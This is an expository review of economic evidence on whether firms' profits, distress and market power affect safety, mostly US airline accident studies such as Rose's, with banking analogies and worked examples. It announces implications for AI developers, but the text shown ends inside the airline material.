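# Profitability, market position and safety performance: evidence from airlines and other industries, and what it implies for AI leaders

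## Why a firm's profits and market position might affect its safety

Airlines, railroads, hospitals, power companies and manufacturers decide how much to spend on preventing accidents. Since at least the 1970s, economists have asked whether a firm's finances and market position influence that decision. One common view is that prosperous firms are safer, because they can afford good maintenance and have more to lose from a disaster. An opposing view is that firms sheltered from competition become careless, an idea that goes back to Adam Smith's complaint that monopoly is an enemy of good management. The question now applies to artificial intelligence too, since a developer well ahead of its rivals could use its lead to be more cautious or to move even faster, or it could do neither.

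Discussions tend to confuse four properties of a firm. *Profitability* is what the firm earns relative to its sales or assets. Many studies measure it by the operating margin, which is operating profit before interest and tax, divided by revenue. *Size* is the scale of its sales, staff or equipment. *Market power* is the ability to keep prices above cost because customers have few alternatives. A *lead* is a technical advantage over rivals. For an AI developer, it is how far the company's best system is ahead of its nearest competitor's. A firm can have one of these properties without another. A supermarket chain may be very large but earn thin margins, a regulated electricity company may make ordinary profits even though its customers have no other supplier, and a start-up may hold a long technical lead while losing money every month.

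Market power is also hard to observe, so researchers often substitute market concentration, meaning how much of a market's sales go to a few firms. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and 0.25 for four equal firms. Concentration is an imperfect substitute because firms in a highly concentrated market may have no market power. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, a review of the economics of airline safety, describes a model in which the only two airlines on a route are equally safe and undercut each other until neither earns a profit.

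### What counts as safety

Safety investment is spending or effort that lowers the chance of harm. For an airline, it includes more frequent maintenance, newer aircraft, more experienced crews and more intensive training (Rose 1990, *Profitability and Product Quality*). Outsiders can seldom observe these inputs or measure them reliably, so most research infers them from outcomes.

US aviation distinguishes accidents, which involve death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, from incidents, which are less severe hazardous events such as near collisions. Accidents are hard to conceal, so the records are good, but they are so rare that the counts mostly reflect chance. The large US airlines in Rose's sample had about three accidents per million departures in the first half of the 1980s, and the average airline had a fatal one roughly once in six years. Incidents were far more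 common, at 87 per million departures, but deciding what counts as one is partly a matter of judgement, and it is hard to catch an airline that fails to report them. Rose points out that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents than careless ones, and so look less safe. Incidents also include more events that are partly the fault of air traffic controllers than accidents do.

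### Where money could enter the decision

It is not obvious that a firm's profits should matter to its safety at all. In Savage's basic model, *S* is the probability that a flight avoids a crash, *e(S)* is the cost per flight of achieving that probability, and *D* is the damage that a crash does to the airline itself, including compensation, higher insurance premiums and lost custom. The expected cost of safety is

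*e(S)* + (1 − *S*) × *D*.

Prevention becomes steadily more expensive as *S* approaches 1. The airline's costs are lowest where one more unit of safety costs exactly *D*, the damage it averts. If passengers will pay for more safety than that, the airline supplies more. The calculation doesn't include profit, so a rich airline and a poor one with the same costs, passengers and *D* would choose the same *S*.

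Finances therefore matter only if something interferes, such as a shortage of cash, owners who do not bear the whole of *D*, or passengers who cannot see *S*. The Federal Aviation Administration's minimum standards limit the effects of all three but do not eliminate them. Airlines can exceed the standards or fail to comply with them, and compliance depends on its cost and the chance of getting caught.

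The simplest way profits might affect safety is that a firm short of cash may put off precautions that are worth their cost. Suppose an engine overhaul costs $1 million today and saves $1.3 million next year in expected repairs and crash costs. An airline that can borrow at 10% would do the work, but one whose lenders want 40% would put off the same overhaul. This mechanism depends on liquidity rather than profitability, since a firm with a good margin and heavy debts can be short of cash, while a firm with a poor margin and a large reserve is not. Once a firm can afford every precaution that is worth its cost, more cash should make no further difference. If this were the main mechanism, profits would therefore affect safety a good deal at financially weak firms and hardly at all at strong ones.

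Firms close to bankruptcy have a further reason to take chances. Under limited liability, owners can lose no more than the firm is worth, so the owners of an almost worthless firm have little to lose. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) illustrates this with an imaginary lender, FirstRisk Bank, which has little capital and poor prospects. Its owners make a risky loan to a technology start-up. If the start-up repays, they collect a large profit; if it fails, the loss falls mostly on the government's deposit insurer. The gamble pays off, and the start-up becomes an industry leader and a valuable long-term client. The owners then turn cautious because they have something valuable that insolvency would destroy. An airline that skips inspections to get through a bad winter is making a similar bet that puts its passengers at risk.

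### Reputation needs a margin

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the most precise account of why profit might protect quality. It considers a firm whose customers cannot judge quality before they buy and whose promises no court enforces. If the firm cheats, every customer hears of it by the next period, and nobody will pay it a high-quality price again. The threat of losing that price might keep the firm honest.

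Under perfect competition, the price of a good product just covers the cost of making it. An honest firm therefore loses nothing when its customers leave, so the threat of losing them does not deter cheating, which is always more profitable. Honesty is worthwhile only if the price exceeds the costs that the firm could recover by closing down, because the firm then has future earnings to lose.

In a simplified form of their condition, a firm earns a margin *m* each period and faces an interest rate *r*. The right to earn *m* forever is worth *m*/*r* today. Let *s* be the one-time saving from cutting quality. The firm keeps its quality if

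*m*/*r* > *s*.

If *r* is 10% and *s* is $15 million, a firm with a margin of $2 million a year maintains its standards, because its future profits are worth $20 million. A firm with a margin of $1 million cuts them, because its future profits are worth only $10 million. The dividing line is a margin of $1.5 million. The interest rate matters as much as the margin. If lenders charge the more profitable firm 15%, its future profits are worth only about $13.3 million, and it too will cut its standards. Financial distress can therefore undermine a reputation even before the margin falls.

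This argument concerns margins above recoverable cost, which need not show up as high profits or come from market power. Klein and Leffler expect that if a price premium attracts new firms, firms will compete by spending the premium on advertising, shopfronts and other assets that lose their value once customers leave. In the end, every firm earns a normal return but still has a great deal to lose. A competitive industry with modest accounting profits and a lot of money sunk in brands or specialised equipment could therefore satisfy the condition, and a study that measures only profits would miss this.

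The condition also depends on whether the firm expects to stay in business. If everyone knows the date on which a firm will close, it has no reason to keep up quality in its last period. Customers expect this and pay only for minimum quality then, so the firm has no reason to keep up quality in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler note that uncertainty about the date can prevent this. Still, a firm that expects to fail soon has little future profit to protect, whatever it earned last year.

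The weakest assumption, when applied to safety, is that customers find out when a firm cheats. If there is only a 50% chance that they do, the expected loss from cheating halves, and a margin of 2 is no longer enough in the example above; the firm would need more than 3. The real chance may be much lower. An airline with 100,000 departures a year and three accidents per million departures expects an accident about every 40 months. If it let its risk double, it would expect one about every 20 months. Passengers watching only that airline would need many years to tell the higher risk from bad luck. Savage reports that airlines rarely even allude to how their safety records compare with their rivals', and that statisticians usually cannot distinguish the records of comparable airlines. Passengers will not pay extra for safety they cannot see, and they may not notice for some time if an airline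 provides less of it.

### The evidence from banks

Economists have tested these arguments most thoroughly in banking. They call the present value of the profits a firm expects to earn if it stays in business its franchise value (or charter value), which is the *m*/*r* of the reputation argument. In the 1980s an average of almost 100 US banks failed each year, the worst rate in half a century, although deposit insurance had given banks an incentive to gamble for fifty years. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tried to explain why the failures took so long to come. Keeley argued that rising competition had reduced banks' charter values, and that owners with less to lose then bought riskier assets and held less capital against losses. The data, in Keeley's working paper of the same title (1988), covered 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986.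 In the best-known reply, *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), Boyd and de Nicoló judged the evidence "mixed" and the theory fragile. They argued that a bank with market power charges more for loans, and businesses that pay higher interest choose riskier projects to cover it, so the bank's loans become riskier even if the bank itself is cautious.

Later evidence is mixed. Demsetz and colleagues followed more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994 and found that those with more franchise value held more capital and better diversified loans. But Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2005), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, found that banks in more concentrated markets earned more and were closer to failure, both among about 2,500 US banks and across 134 countries. Both results are correlations, and they concern different properties. A bank can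 owe its franchise value to efficient management, while concentration describes the whole market.

The cleanest test comes from nineteenth-century US banking. Founding a national bank in a town with more than 6,000 inhabitants required twice as much capital as in a smaller town, and the rule applied only to new banks. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, compared towns that a census had just put above the threshold with towns just below it. Existing banks in both groups faced the same rules and differed only in how easily a competitor could enter. There was also no deposit insurance or central bank to confound the comparison. Banks in towns where entry was harder took less risk and failed less often. In the working-paper version, Carlson, Correia and Luck (2018), the gap in failure rates is about 5 percentage points over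 ten years. Only about 4% of banks failed on average, so the direction of that estimate is more reliable than its size.

This is good evidence that market power can make firms more careful, but the sheltered banks were also less useful, and part of their safety came from doing less business. Their lending grew 13 to 15 percentage points more slowly over the decade, and their towns had less farm output per head. Also, unlike a plane crash or a chemical leak, a bank failure destroys the firm itself, so the owners always lose money.

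### Why a secure firm might not bother

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that a firm's owners run it, which is mostly untrue of large companies. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, cite a sample of large US public companies in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of the firm. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." On this view, managers of a firm with market power might use it to avoid difficult decisions.

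Bertrand and Mullainathan tested the idea with laws that many US states passed in the 1980s to obstruct hostile takeovers. The laws covered firms incorporated in the state, wherever their factories stood, so two plants in New York could share the same local economy while only one belonged to a newly protected firm. The study compared such plants using a difference-in-differences method, which takes the change in protected firms' plants after a law passed and subtracts the change in unprotected firms' plants over the same period. In protected firms, wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar staff. Managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Productivity and the return on capital fell.

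The laws changed the threat of takeover, not firms' market power. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2009) examined whether their effects varied with competition by grouping firms by how concentrated their industries were. After the laws passed, return on assets fell by 1.5 percentage points in the most concentrated fifth of industries and by 0.1 points in the least concentrated fifth. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose only where competition was weak. Critics have since argued that many findings from these laws depend on ignoring the other takeover defences firms already had, so the exact figures are open to doubt.

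Neither study measured safety, and managers' desire for a quiet life could improve or worsen it. Managers who dislike upheaval may avoid reckless expansion and spend freely on staff who ask for more training or better equipment. But they may also keep an old plant running long after they should have closed it, or put off a confrontation over a known defect. The fall in plant closures is a warning sign, since old equipment often needs the most care.

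Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that spare resources cushion a firm against shocks. They called these resources slack, meaning whatever a firm has beyond what it needs to keep its workers, suppliers and owners from leaving. Slack builds up in good years as generous staffing, higher pay and favourite projects, and managers cut it in bad years. It can take the form of a spare maintenance crew or a schedule with room for another week of tests, but it can also be a lavish headquarters, and the theory doesn't predict that firms will spend it on safety. Cyert and March also argued that managers look hardest for changes when results fall below their aspiration level, the profit target they judge themselves against. A firm comfortably above its target therefore has the means to improve safety but little to prompt it, while a firm below its target searches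 hard for changes and may cut maintenance to save money.

Market power can distort quality even when managers serve the owners perfectly. Michael Spence showed why in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A monopolist that charges everyone the same price bases its quality decisions on the customers who are close to leaving, because they limit what it can charge. For example, a ferry company with no competitors might be able to provide better lifeboats for $30 per passenger. The average passenger would pay $50 for them, but the passengers who are only just willing to travel would pay $20. The company can therefore raise the fare by only $20 without losing anyone, which is $10 less than the lifeboats cost. If its fare already maximises profit, raising it further and losing passengers would not help. The company does not buy the lifeboats, although passengers as a group value them at far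 more than they cost.

If the hesitant passengers are the nervous ones, the result reverses, and the company provides more safety than the average passenger wants. In Spence's argument, the effect of monopoly on safety therefore depends on which passengers are close to deciding not to travel. Competition might serve cautious passengers better, since a rival could offer them a safer boat at a higher fare. Savage notes that standard theory predicts this, because firms that differ in quality can avoid a price war. This again requires that passengers can tell which boat is safer.

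### Harm greater than the firm

Some harm falls on people who are neither owners nor customers. Economists call this an externality, and courts can correct it by making the firm pay. But even a very rich firm can cause more harm than it can pay for.

Suppose a chemical company is worth $20 billion and runs a 1% risk each year of a disaster that would do $200 billion of harm. A new containment system would remove the risk for $500 million a year. The expected harm is 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion a year, so the system is worth four times its cost. But the most the owners can lose is the company, so their expected loss is only 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million a year, and they save money by going without the system. If the company doubled in value, their expected loss would rise to $400 million a year, still less than the system's cost. The owners would buy the system out of self-interest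 only if the company were worth more than $50 billion. Even then, they would refuse a precaution that cost much more than $500 million a year, including one that cost less than the $2 billion of expected harm it prevented.

Owners take more care when they have more value at stake, as the franchise-value argument implies, but harm beyond the value of the firm does not make them any more careful. Compulsory insurance, a safety regulator or the managers themselves can make up for some of this missing care. Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, but many real managers would not knowingly run a 1% risk of killing their neighbours. Slack in a profitable firm gives managers room to act on their scruples, or to pursue other aims if they have none.

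## Nancy Rose's studies of US airlines, 1957 to 1986

US airlines that fly large aircraft report their finances to the government and can hardly hide an accident, so their records are a good way to test whether profits affect safety. The economist Nancy Rose carried out the central tests between 1987 and 1991 and found that airlines had somewhat fewer accidents after profitable years. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample and may not exist among the six largest.

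### Why earlier studies could not settle the question

In 1979 David Graham and Marianne Bowes examined whether an airline's finances affected its accidents, maintenance spending or service complaints, in a report to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled airline fares and routes. Devra Golbe's *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986) compared profits and accidents at 11 trunk airlines, the long-established carriers on the main domestic routes, for 1963–66 and 1967–70. The more profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Golbe got the same result for the whole industry from 1952 to 1972, after allowing for the number of departures and the state of the economy. In *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (1987), Rose judged that neither study gave much support to the idea that low profits make airlines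 less safe.

One study from the same years did find a link between airlines' financial condition and their results in a special round of government inspections in 1984. But only 59 of the 303 airlines inspected had usable financial data, and the study did not control for other differences between the airlines. According to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1988), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, as many studies had found a relationship between finances and safety as had found none.

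The studies that found no effect could have missed a real one because accidents are so rare. Each of Golbe's two periods contained 44 airline-years. The average airline in Rose's later data had 1.35 accidents a year, which would give about 60 accidents in 44 airline-years. If the more profitable and less profitable halves of the airlines were equally safe, the expected number of accidents would be 30 in each half. A count of 30 typically varies by five or six through chance alone, so a split of 35 to 25 would be unremarkable. Trunk airlines were bigger than average and had more accidents, but even with three times as many, chance would typically make the two halves differ by about 15%. The effect Rose eventually estimated would make them differ by only about 12%. Her 1990 sample contained roughly 980 accidents, which reduces the typical chance difference to about 6%.

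Which airlines the early studies covered may have mattered as much as how many. In *Fear of Flying?*, a review of research on airline safety, Rose (1991) pointed out that these studies tended to cover only the largest carriers, where any effect of profits on safety seems to be weakest.

### How the 1990 model works

The 1990 study covers 35 large scheduled passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Eleven of them left the industry before the period ended, mostly through mergers, and nine joined after the government stopped controlling entry and fares in 1978. The data cover 726 carrier-years (one carrier-year is one airline in one year). Rose left out charter, cargo and commuter airlines (the last of which fly small aircraft), chiefly because comparable data did not exist.

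Maintenance spending turned out to be a confusing guide to airline safety. In the 1987 paper, Rose sorted airlines by their maintenance spending per mile in six successive periods. In five of the six, the low spenders had significantly lower accident rates, between half and two-thirds of the high spenders'. International airlines probably explain part of this, since they spent heavily on maintenance and also had more accidents. The 1990 model therefore relates airlines' finances directly to their accidents, without trying to measure whether profitable airlines took more precautions.

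Accidents come in whole numbers, and usually small ones, so the model uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens when there are many independent chances for it. If an airline expects μ accidents in a year, the probability of exactly *n* is

e^(−μ) × μ^*n* / *n*!

An airline with an expected 1.35 accidents a year has a 26% chance of having none in a given year and a 15% chance of having three or more, so one year's accident count is weak evidence of its risk.

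The expected number depends on how much the airline flies and on its characteristics:

μ = *D* × exp(*Xb*)

*D* is the number of departures in thousands, *X* is a list of the airline's characteristics, and *b* is the list of their coefficients. The exponential keeps the accident rate above zero and makes a change in any characteristic raise or lower the rate by a percentage. If the coefficient on the operating margin is −1, a margin one percentage point higher goes with about 1% fewer accidents per departure. Rose estimated the coefficients as the values that made the 726 observed accident counts most probable.

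The characteristic of most interest is the airline's operating margin in the previous year. Accidents are expensive, so a low margin in the same year could be a result of an accident rather than a cause. Cuts in maintenance or training also take time to affect safety. The other characteristics are the average length of the airline's flights, the total distance it has flown since 1954, the share of its departures that are international, and whether it is an Alaskan airline. The main model also estimates a separate effect for each year, to account for better aircraft, new rules, congestion and anything else that affects all airlines at once.

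Estimates from a Poisson model can look more precise than they are if accident counts vary more than the distribution implies. Rose tested for this extra variation and found no sign of it. But an airline with more accidents than the model predicted in one year tended to have slightly more than predicted in the next, so the true uncertainty may be a little greater than the published figures indicate.

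### Profits and accidents

The coefficient on the previous year's operating margin was −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher therefore goes with about 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the sample's accident rate in the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. An airline with 100,000 departures a year would have one fewer accident every 40 years.

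This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The estimate is 1.8 standard errors from zero, and if profits had no effect, chance would produce a result at least that far from zero about 7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for one extra point of margin runs from 2% fewer accidents to 0.1% more. Other factors in the model had much larger effects. Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere, and foreign flights carried 35% more risk than domestic ones.

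The link with fatal accidents appears stronger. In the 1991 review, Rose estimated that a five-point rise in the margin reduces total accidents by about 5% and fatal accidents by more than 15%. The estimate for fatal accidents is less precise because they are much rarer.

Even a precise correlation between profits and safety could arise because good managers produce both. A well-run airline might always earn a margin of 8% and have one accident per million departures, while a badly run one always earns 2% and has four. Comparing them would show a strong link between profit and safety, even though profits had not affected either airline's safety.

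Rose dealt with this by adding carrier effects, which remove each airline's long-run average accident rate. The two imaginary airlines would then contribute nothing to the estimate, because neither ever departs from its own average. The estimate depends instead on whether an airline has more accidents than usual after a year in which it earned less than usual. With carrier effects, the estimated link between margins and accidents became larger and more precise. If permanent differences in management had created the correlation, it should have shrunk or vanished. The result also counts against the idea that safe airlines earn more because passengers pay them a premium, since a lasting premium would be part of the airline's average too.

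Rose took this as support for a causal interpretation. But carrier effects control only for characteristics of an airline that don't change over time. Events the model doesn't measure, such as a new chief executive, a rushed expansion or a bitter dispute with the pilots, might damage an airline's profits in one year and its safety in the next.

In an unpublished 1989 paper, William Evans applied similar methods to 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987 and obtained almost the same estimate, though a less precise one. His result is only partly independent support, because the two samples overlap. He also used the current year's margin, which an accident that year could have reduced.

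### Small and large airlines

Rose next let the effect of profits differ with airline size. The 15 small airlines averaged fewer than 75,000 departures a year and included the Alaskan and Hawaiian carriers and newcomers such as Midway and New York Air. The 14 medium airlines averaged between 75,000 and 225,000. The six large airlines, with more than 225,000, were American, Delta, Eastern, Trans World, United and USAir. The study leaves out commuter airlines, so even its small airlines were large for the industry.

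The table gives the coefficient on the previous year's margin in Rose's main models. A negative coefficient means that higher margins were followed by fewer accidents or incidents.

| Outcome and model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, with year effects | −2.28 | −0.85 | 0.02 |
| Accidents, with a steady time trend | −2.04 | −0.44 | 0.17 |
| Accidents, with year and carrier effects | −2.78 | −1.80 | −0.69 |
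| Incidents, margin only | −4.19 | −2.72 | 0.73 |
| Incidents, margin and interest coverage | −8.35 | −2.55 | 1.42 |
| Incidents, margin and working capital | −4.12 | −1.92 | 1.05 |

Suppose a small airline has 50,000 departures a year and a large one has 400,000. Both start with 3.42 accidents per million departures, and both have their margin fall from 6% to −4%. The small airline initially expects 0.171 accidents a year. With the coefficient from the first row, the fall in margin multiplies this by exp(−2.28 × −0.10), or 1.26, which raises it to 0.215, or from one accident every 5.8 years to one every 4.7 years. The large airline's expected number barely changes, from 1.368 accidents a year to 1.366.

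The carrier-effects model gives a different result for the large airline. Its expected accidents rise by 7%, from 1.37 to 1.46 a year, while the small airline's rise by 32%, from 0.17 to 0.23. The large airline now has the larger absolute increase, nearly 0.10 extra accidents a year against 0.05, because it flies eight times as much. A weak effect at a large firm can do more harm than a strong effect at a small one, so it matters a good deal whether the coefficient for large airlines is really zero.

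The accident data are too imprecise to show whether profits affect large airlines' accidents. In the carrier-effects model, the 95% confidence interval for these airlines runs from about −1.8 to +0.5. Profits might have no effect on their accidents, or as much effect as the model estimates for medium-sized airlines. The data also don't establish that the effect varies with airline size. Rose could not reject the hypothesis that the coefficients are the same for all three size groups. If they were the same, differences as large as those in the first row of the table would appear by chance more than 20% of the time.

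Rose's 1987 paper, which divided airlines by type, is another reason to be careful with the size pattern. Among the trunk airlines, which included most of the largest, higher margins were associated with considerably fewer accidents, although this estimate was not statistically significant. Among the smaller regional airlines, then called local service carriers, higher margins were associated with more accidents. The 1987 paper used cruder methods than the 1990 paper and different groups, but the size pattern evidently depends on how airlines are grouped.

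Rose's work up to 1989 did not persuade Leon Moses and Ian Savage, who edited the book in which the 1987 paper appeared. In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (1990), they called the evidence for a link "very slim and confined to the smaller carriers".

### Incidents from 1981 to 1986

Incidents are far more common than accidents, so they can reveal smaller differences. Rose had incident counts for 26 airlines over six years and included year and carrier effects in all the analyses. For small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. The association was weaker for medium airlines, and large airlines reported more incidents when their margins were higher.

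At the sample's average rate of 87 incidents per million departures, the small airline in the example above would expect about 4.4 incidents a year. In the margin-only model, a ten-point fall in its margin would raise that to 6.6, while the same fall would lower the large airline's expected number from 35 to 32. This time the test rejects equal effects across the three groups, because differences this large would occur by chance less than 0.5% of the time if the effects were equal.

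The incident results are probably less precise than they appear. Rose also examined interest coverage, a firm's earnings divided by its interest payments. She estimated a separate coefficient for each of three size groups, and all three are more than three standard errors from zero, which would normally make them highly significant. Yet a joint test could not reject the hypothesis that all three are zero. These results are hard to reconcile unless the standard errors are too small. If they are, the result for large airlines, which looks firmly positive, might also be indistinguishable from zero.

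A more basic problem with the incident counts is that airlines and inspectors decide what to report. The counts come from the Federal Aviation Administration's Accident and Incident Data System, which covers events ranging from a loss of cabin pressure to a landing in weather below the permitted minimum. The system's manager told GAO that there was no effective quality control over the reports and that some contained obvious errors. Rose found that, other things being equal, international flights had only 1% to 5% as many reported incidents as domestic ones, although they were riskier in the accident data. She suspected that many incidents abroad went unreported.

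The most likely reporting bias is that airlines in financial trouble conceal more of their incidents, which would make them look safer than they are. If so, the true link between low profits and danger at small and medium airlines is stronger than Rose's estimate. At large airlines, the same bias could explain why reported incidents rose with profits. If a large airline had 40 incidents every year but reported 80% of them when it was prosperous and 70% when it was not, its reported incidents would fall from 32 to 28 in bad years without any change in safety. The incident data therefore do not show that profits make large airlines more dangerous.

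It is also unclear how well incidents predict accidents. The US Aviation Safety Commission found little correlation between the two, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Risk Indicators and Their Link* (1991). An airline that cuts its incidents by a fifth may therefore not have cut its risk of a crash by nearly as much.

### Why size might matter

Rose offered three possible reasons why profits might matter less for safety at large airlines. Regulators may watch them more closely, they may find it easier to raise money, and the public may know more about how safe they are. Any of these would keep a large airline's precautions steady when its profits rose or fell. Rose acknowledged that the data could not distinguish between them.

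Regulators plausibly watch large airlines more closely, since an inspectorate with limited staff would sensibly start where most of the flights are. A large airline also has enough accidents and incidents for inspectors to notice sooner if its standards slip. On this account, large airlines have less freedom than small ones to cut back on safety, but are not more conscientious. Rose suggested that the government could direct extra inspections towards smaller airlines in financial difficulty.

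Easier access to money fits the theory that firms short of cash put off worthwhile precautions, since a large airline can borrow to get through a bad year, but Rose's direct measures of liquidity do not consistently fit it. Among medium airlines, more working capital (short-term assets minus short-term debts) went with fewer incidents, as the theory predicts. Among small airlines, more working capital and better interest coverage both went with more incidents. Rose found these results difficult to interpret, and they make it hard to argue that a shortage of cash explains the link between low profits and poor safety at small airlines.

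The third explanation, better public information, is the least convincing. A large airline's record reveals its risk sooner than a small one's, but even GAO found too few accidents to tell similar airlines apart, so passengers probably could not do so either.

The pattern may also have more to do with financial distress than with size. From 1981 to 1986 the small airlines in the incident data had an average margin of −0.8%, compared with 2.3% for the large ones, and their margins varied much more, so they made heavy losses more often. Rose's model assumes that each point of margin changes the accident rate by the same percentage at every level of profit, so a fall from 12% to 10% has the same effect as a fall from 0% to −2%. If profits affect safety only when a firm is close to failure, the model would show a strong effect for small airlines and a weak one for large airlines, even if airlines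 of every size responded to distress in the same way. Peter Madsen later dropped the assumption of a constant effect in a study of airlines' profit targets.

### Profits across the whole industry

In the 1987 paper, Rose tested whether accidents increase after years when the whole industry does badly, as one might expect if low profits make airlines less safe. She compared the industry's average margin with its accidents in the following year, from 1956 to 1984. The accident record was slightly worse after high-profit years, whether measured by total accidents, accidents per departure or fatal accidents. None of these results was statistically significant, and using the current year's margin instead did not change them.

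This does not contradict the results for individual airlines. With only 29 annual observations, a modest effect would be hard to detect. The industry's profits also move with the economy, and a boom may bring hazards, such as crowded airports and inexperienced staff, that offset any benefit from higher margins.

The main model in the 1990 study has a separate effect for each year, so it compares airlines with one another in the same year and leaves out industry-wide changes. The results show that an airline doing worse financially than its rivals tends to have more accidents. A policy that raised every airline's profits by the same amount would not change those comparisons, so the results give no direct evidence that it would make flying safer.

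### Profit is not market power

The 1990 study does not measure competition. An airline might earn a high margin because it is the only one on its routes, because its costs are low or because its home region is booming, and the model does not distinguish between these causes. For most of the period, the Civil Aeronautics Board restricted entry and price competition, so almost every airline in the sample had some protection from rivals. Their margins still differed widely, which suggests that much of the variation came from something other than market power.

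An airline's size is a poor proxy for its market position. The industry's six largest airlines competed with one another on many important routes, and in the early 1980s they kept only about two cents of operating profit from each dollar of revenue. None of them resembled a company with a secure hold on its market and ample profits. Even if the estimates for large airlines were precise, they would show how big firms with thin margins respond to somewhat better or worse years.

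## Later airline studies: profit targets, distress and concentration

After 1990, researchers repeated Rose's test with other measures of financial health, longer records and airlines from other countries. Most also found more accidents at financially weaker airlines. The main exception is Peter Madsen's study of profit targets, which found that airlines were safest when they earned either much more or much less than they had recently. Two other studies linked higher market concentration, which Rose did not measure, to fewer accidents or injuries, but neither can show that market power was the cause.

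### Debt, bond ratings and longer records

An airline can raise its operating margin in the short term by skipping maintenance, so a good margin can be misleading. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, therefore used debt instead to measure the financial condition of Canadian airlines. If they were right about margins, Rose's method understated the danger of low profits, because some of the airlines with good margins were skimping on maintenance. Later authors disagree about what the debt measure showed. Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, call the results mixed, while Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker (2025), in *Flying safe*, count them as evidence that financially stronger airlines have fewer accidents.

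Noronha and Singal (2004), in *Financial health and airline safety*, measured airlines' financial health by their bond ratings, which grade how likely a company is to repay its lenders. An airline rated one full letter grade higher was 10% less likely to have a mishap. Phillips and Sertsios object that the study only compared airlines with one another, so good management could explain both the high ratings and the low accident rates. Comparing each airline with its own average, as Rose did, would avoid this problem, but bond ratings barely change from year to year, and agencies often lower them only after a default.

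Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, extended the American record and again found more accidents at less profitable airlines, especially the smaller regional ones. Their data ran from 1955 to 2002, including all thirty years that Rose studied. Adding sixteen more years did not overturn her result, but because the data overlap so much, the study is only partly independent support for it.

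Later studies covered many countries. Fardnia and colleagues (2020) examined accidents from 1990 to 2009 and found fewer at more profitable airlines, according to Khadivar and colleagues. *Flying safe* itself covers seventy countries from 1990 to 2016 and tests whether an airline's leadership matters for safety after allowing for its finances. Airlines had more accidents if their directors were less qualified, had many other commitments or changed often, and fewer if their chief executive had served longer. Airlines based in countries with stronger law enforcement and better aviation infrastructure had better safety records.

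These results are also correlations. A chief executive can lose the job because of a serious accident, which would by itself link long tenure with safety. But the results strengthen the concern that a change of leadership could harm both profits and safety, a possibility that Rose's carrier effects cannot rule out.

### Distress, bankruptcy and rising costs

Phillips and Sertsios distinguished between being close to bankruptcy and being in it, two conditions that studies of profit usually mix. They followed 21 US airlines quarter by quarter from 1997 to 2008. Eight went bankrupt at least once, always under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. They estimated each airline's probability of default from its debts and share price. They measured quality by delays and mishandled baggage, and left out accidents because these are so rare.

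Poor service can push an airline towards bankruptcy, so a simple correlation would not show which came first. Phillips and Sertsios therefore looked for something that alters the risk of default without directly affecting service, and chose the share of an airline's assets that creditors could recover in a liquidation. Airlines with a larger share can borrow more, and more debt makes default more likely. Using this measure, they found that service got worse as the risk of default rose. It improved again once airlines entered bankruptcy.

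Quality recovered in bankruptcy, before the airlines were financially healthy, probably because they needed cash less urgently and their managers were planning further ahead. An airline close to failure may survive another quarter by spending less on service, and if it fails anyway, its lenders bear much of the cost of the lost customers. In bankruptcy, most creditors have to wait for their money and managers must convince a judge that the business has a future, so they have a reason to look after customers again. This explanation fits Klein and Leffler's argument about reputation.

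Safety may not follow the same pattern. Passengers notice lost luggage but will probably never hear of a postponed inspection, so a distressed airline might find it easier to cut back on inspections. However, the Federal Aviation Administration polices maintenance and not lost luggage, which could deter such cuts. Phillips and Sertsios cite earlier work that found service and safety to be highly correlated, but this does not show that both decline when a particular airline gets into financial trouble.

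Financial pressure can also affect every airline at once. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) related the monthly number of US accidents from 1990 to 2014 to fuel prices, interest rates and other economic conditions. A 10% rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by 8% to 9% more accidents. It was also followed by more workplace safety violations per government inspection, which suggests that managers were cutting corners. This seems to contradict Rose's finding that the industry's record was, if anything, slightly worse after good years. However, the accident result depends on using a three-month delay, as accidents did not rise significantly in the same month as fuel prices or in the two months after.

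### Airlines close to their profit targets

Madsen's *Perils and Profits* (2013) dropped the assumption that safety steadily improves or worsens as profits rise. It covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a plane struck by a baggage cart. Madsen compared each airline's profitability with a target based on its recent performance. BYU News, the news service of Madsen's university, reported in *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* that an accident became 7% less likely for every 10% an airline's profitability was above or below its target. The pattern held when Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents.

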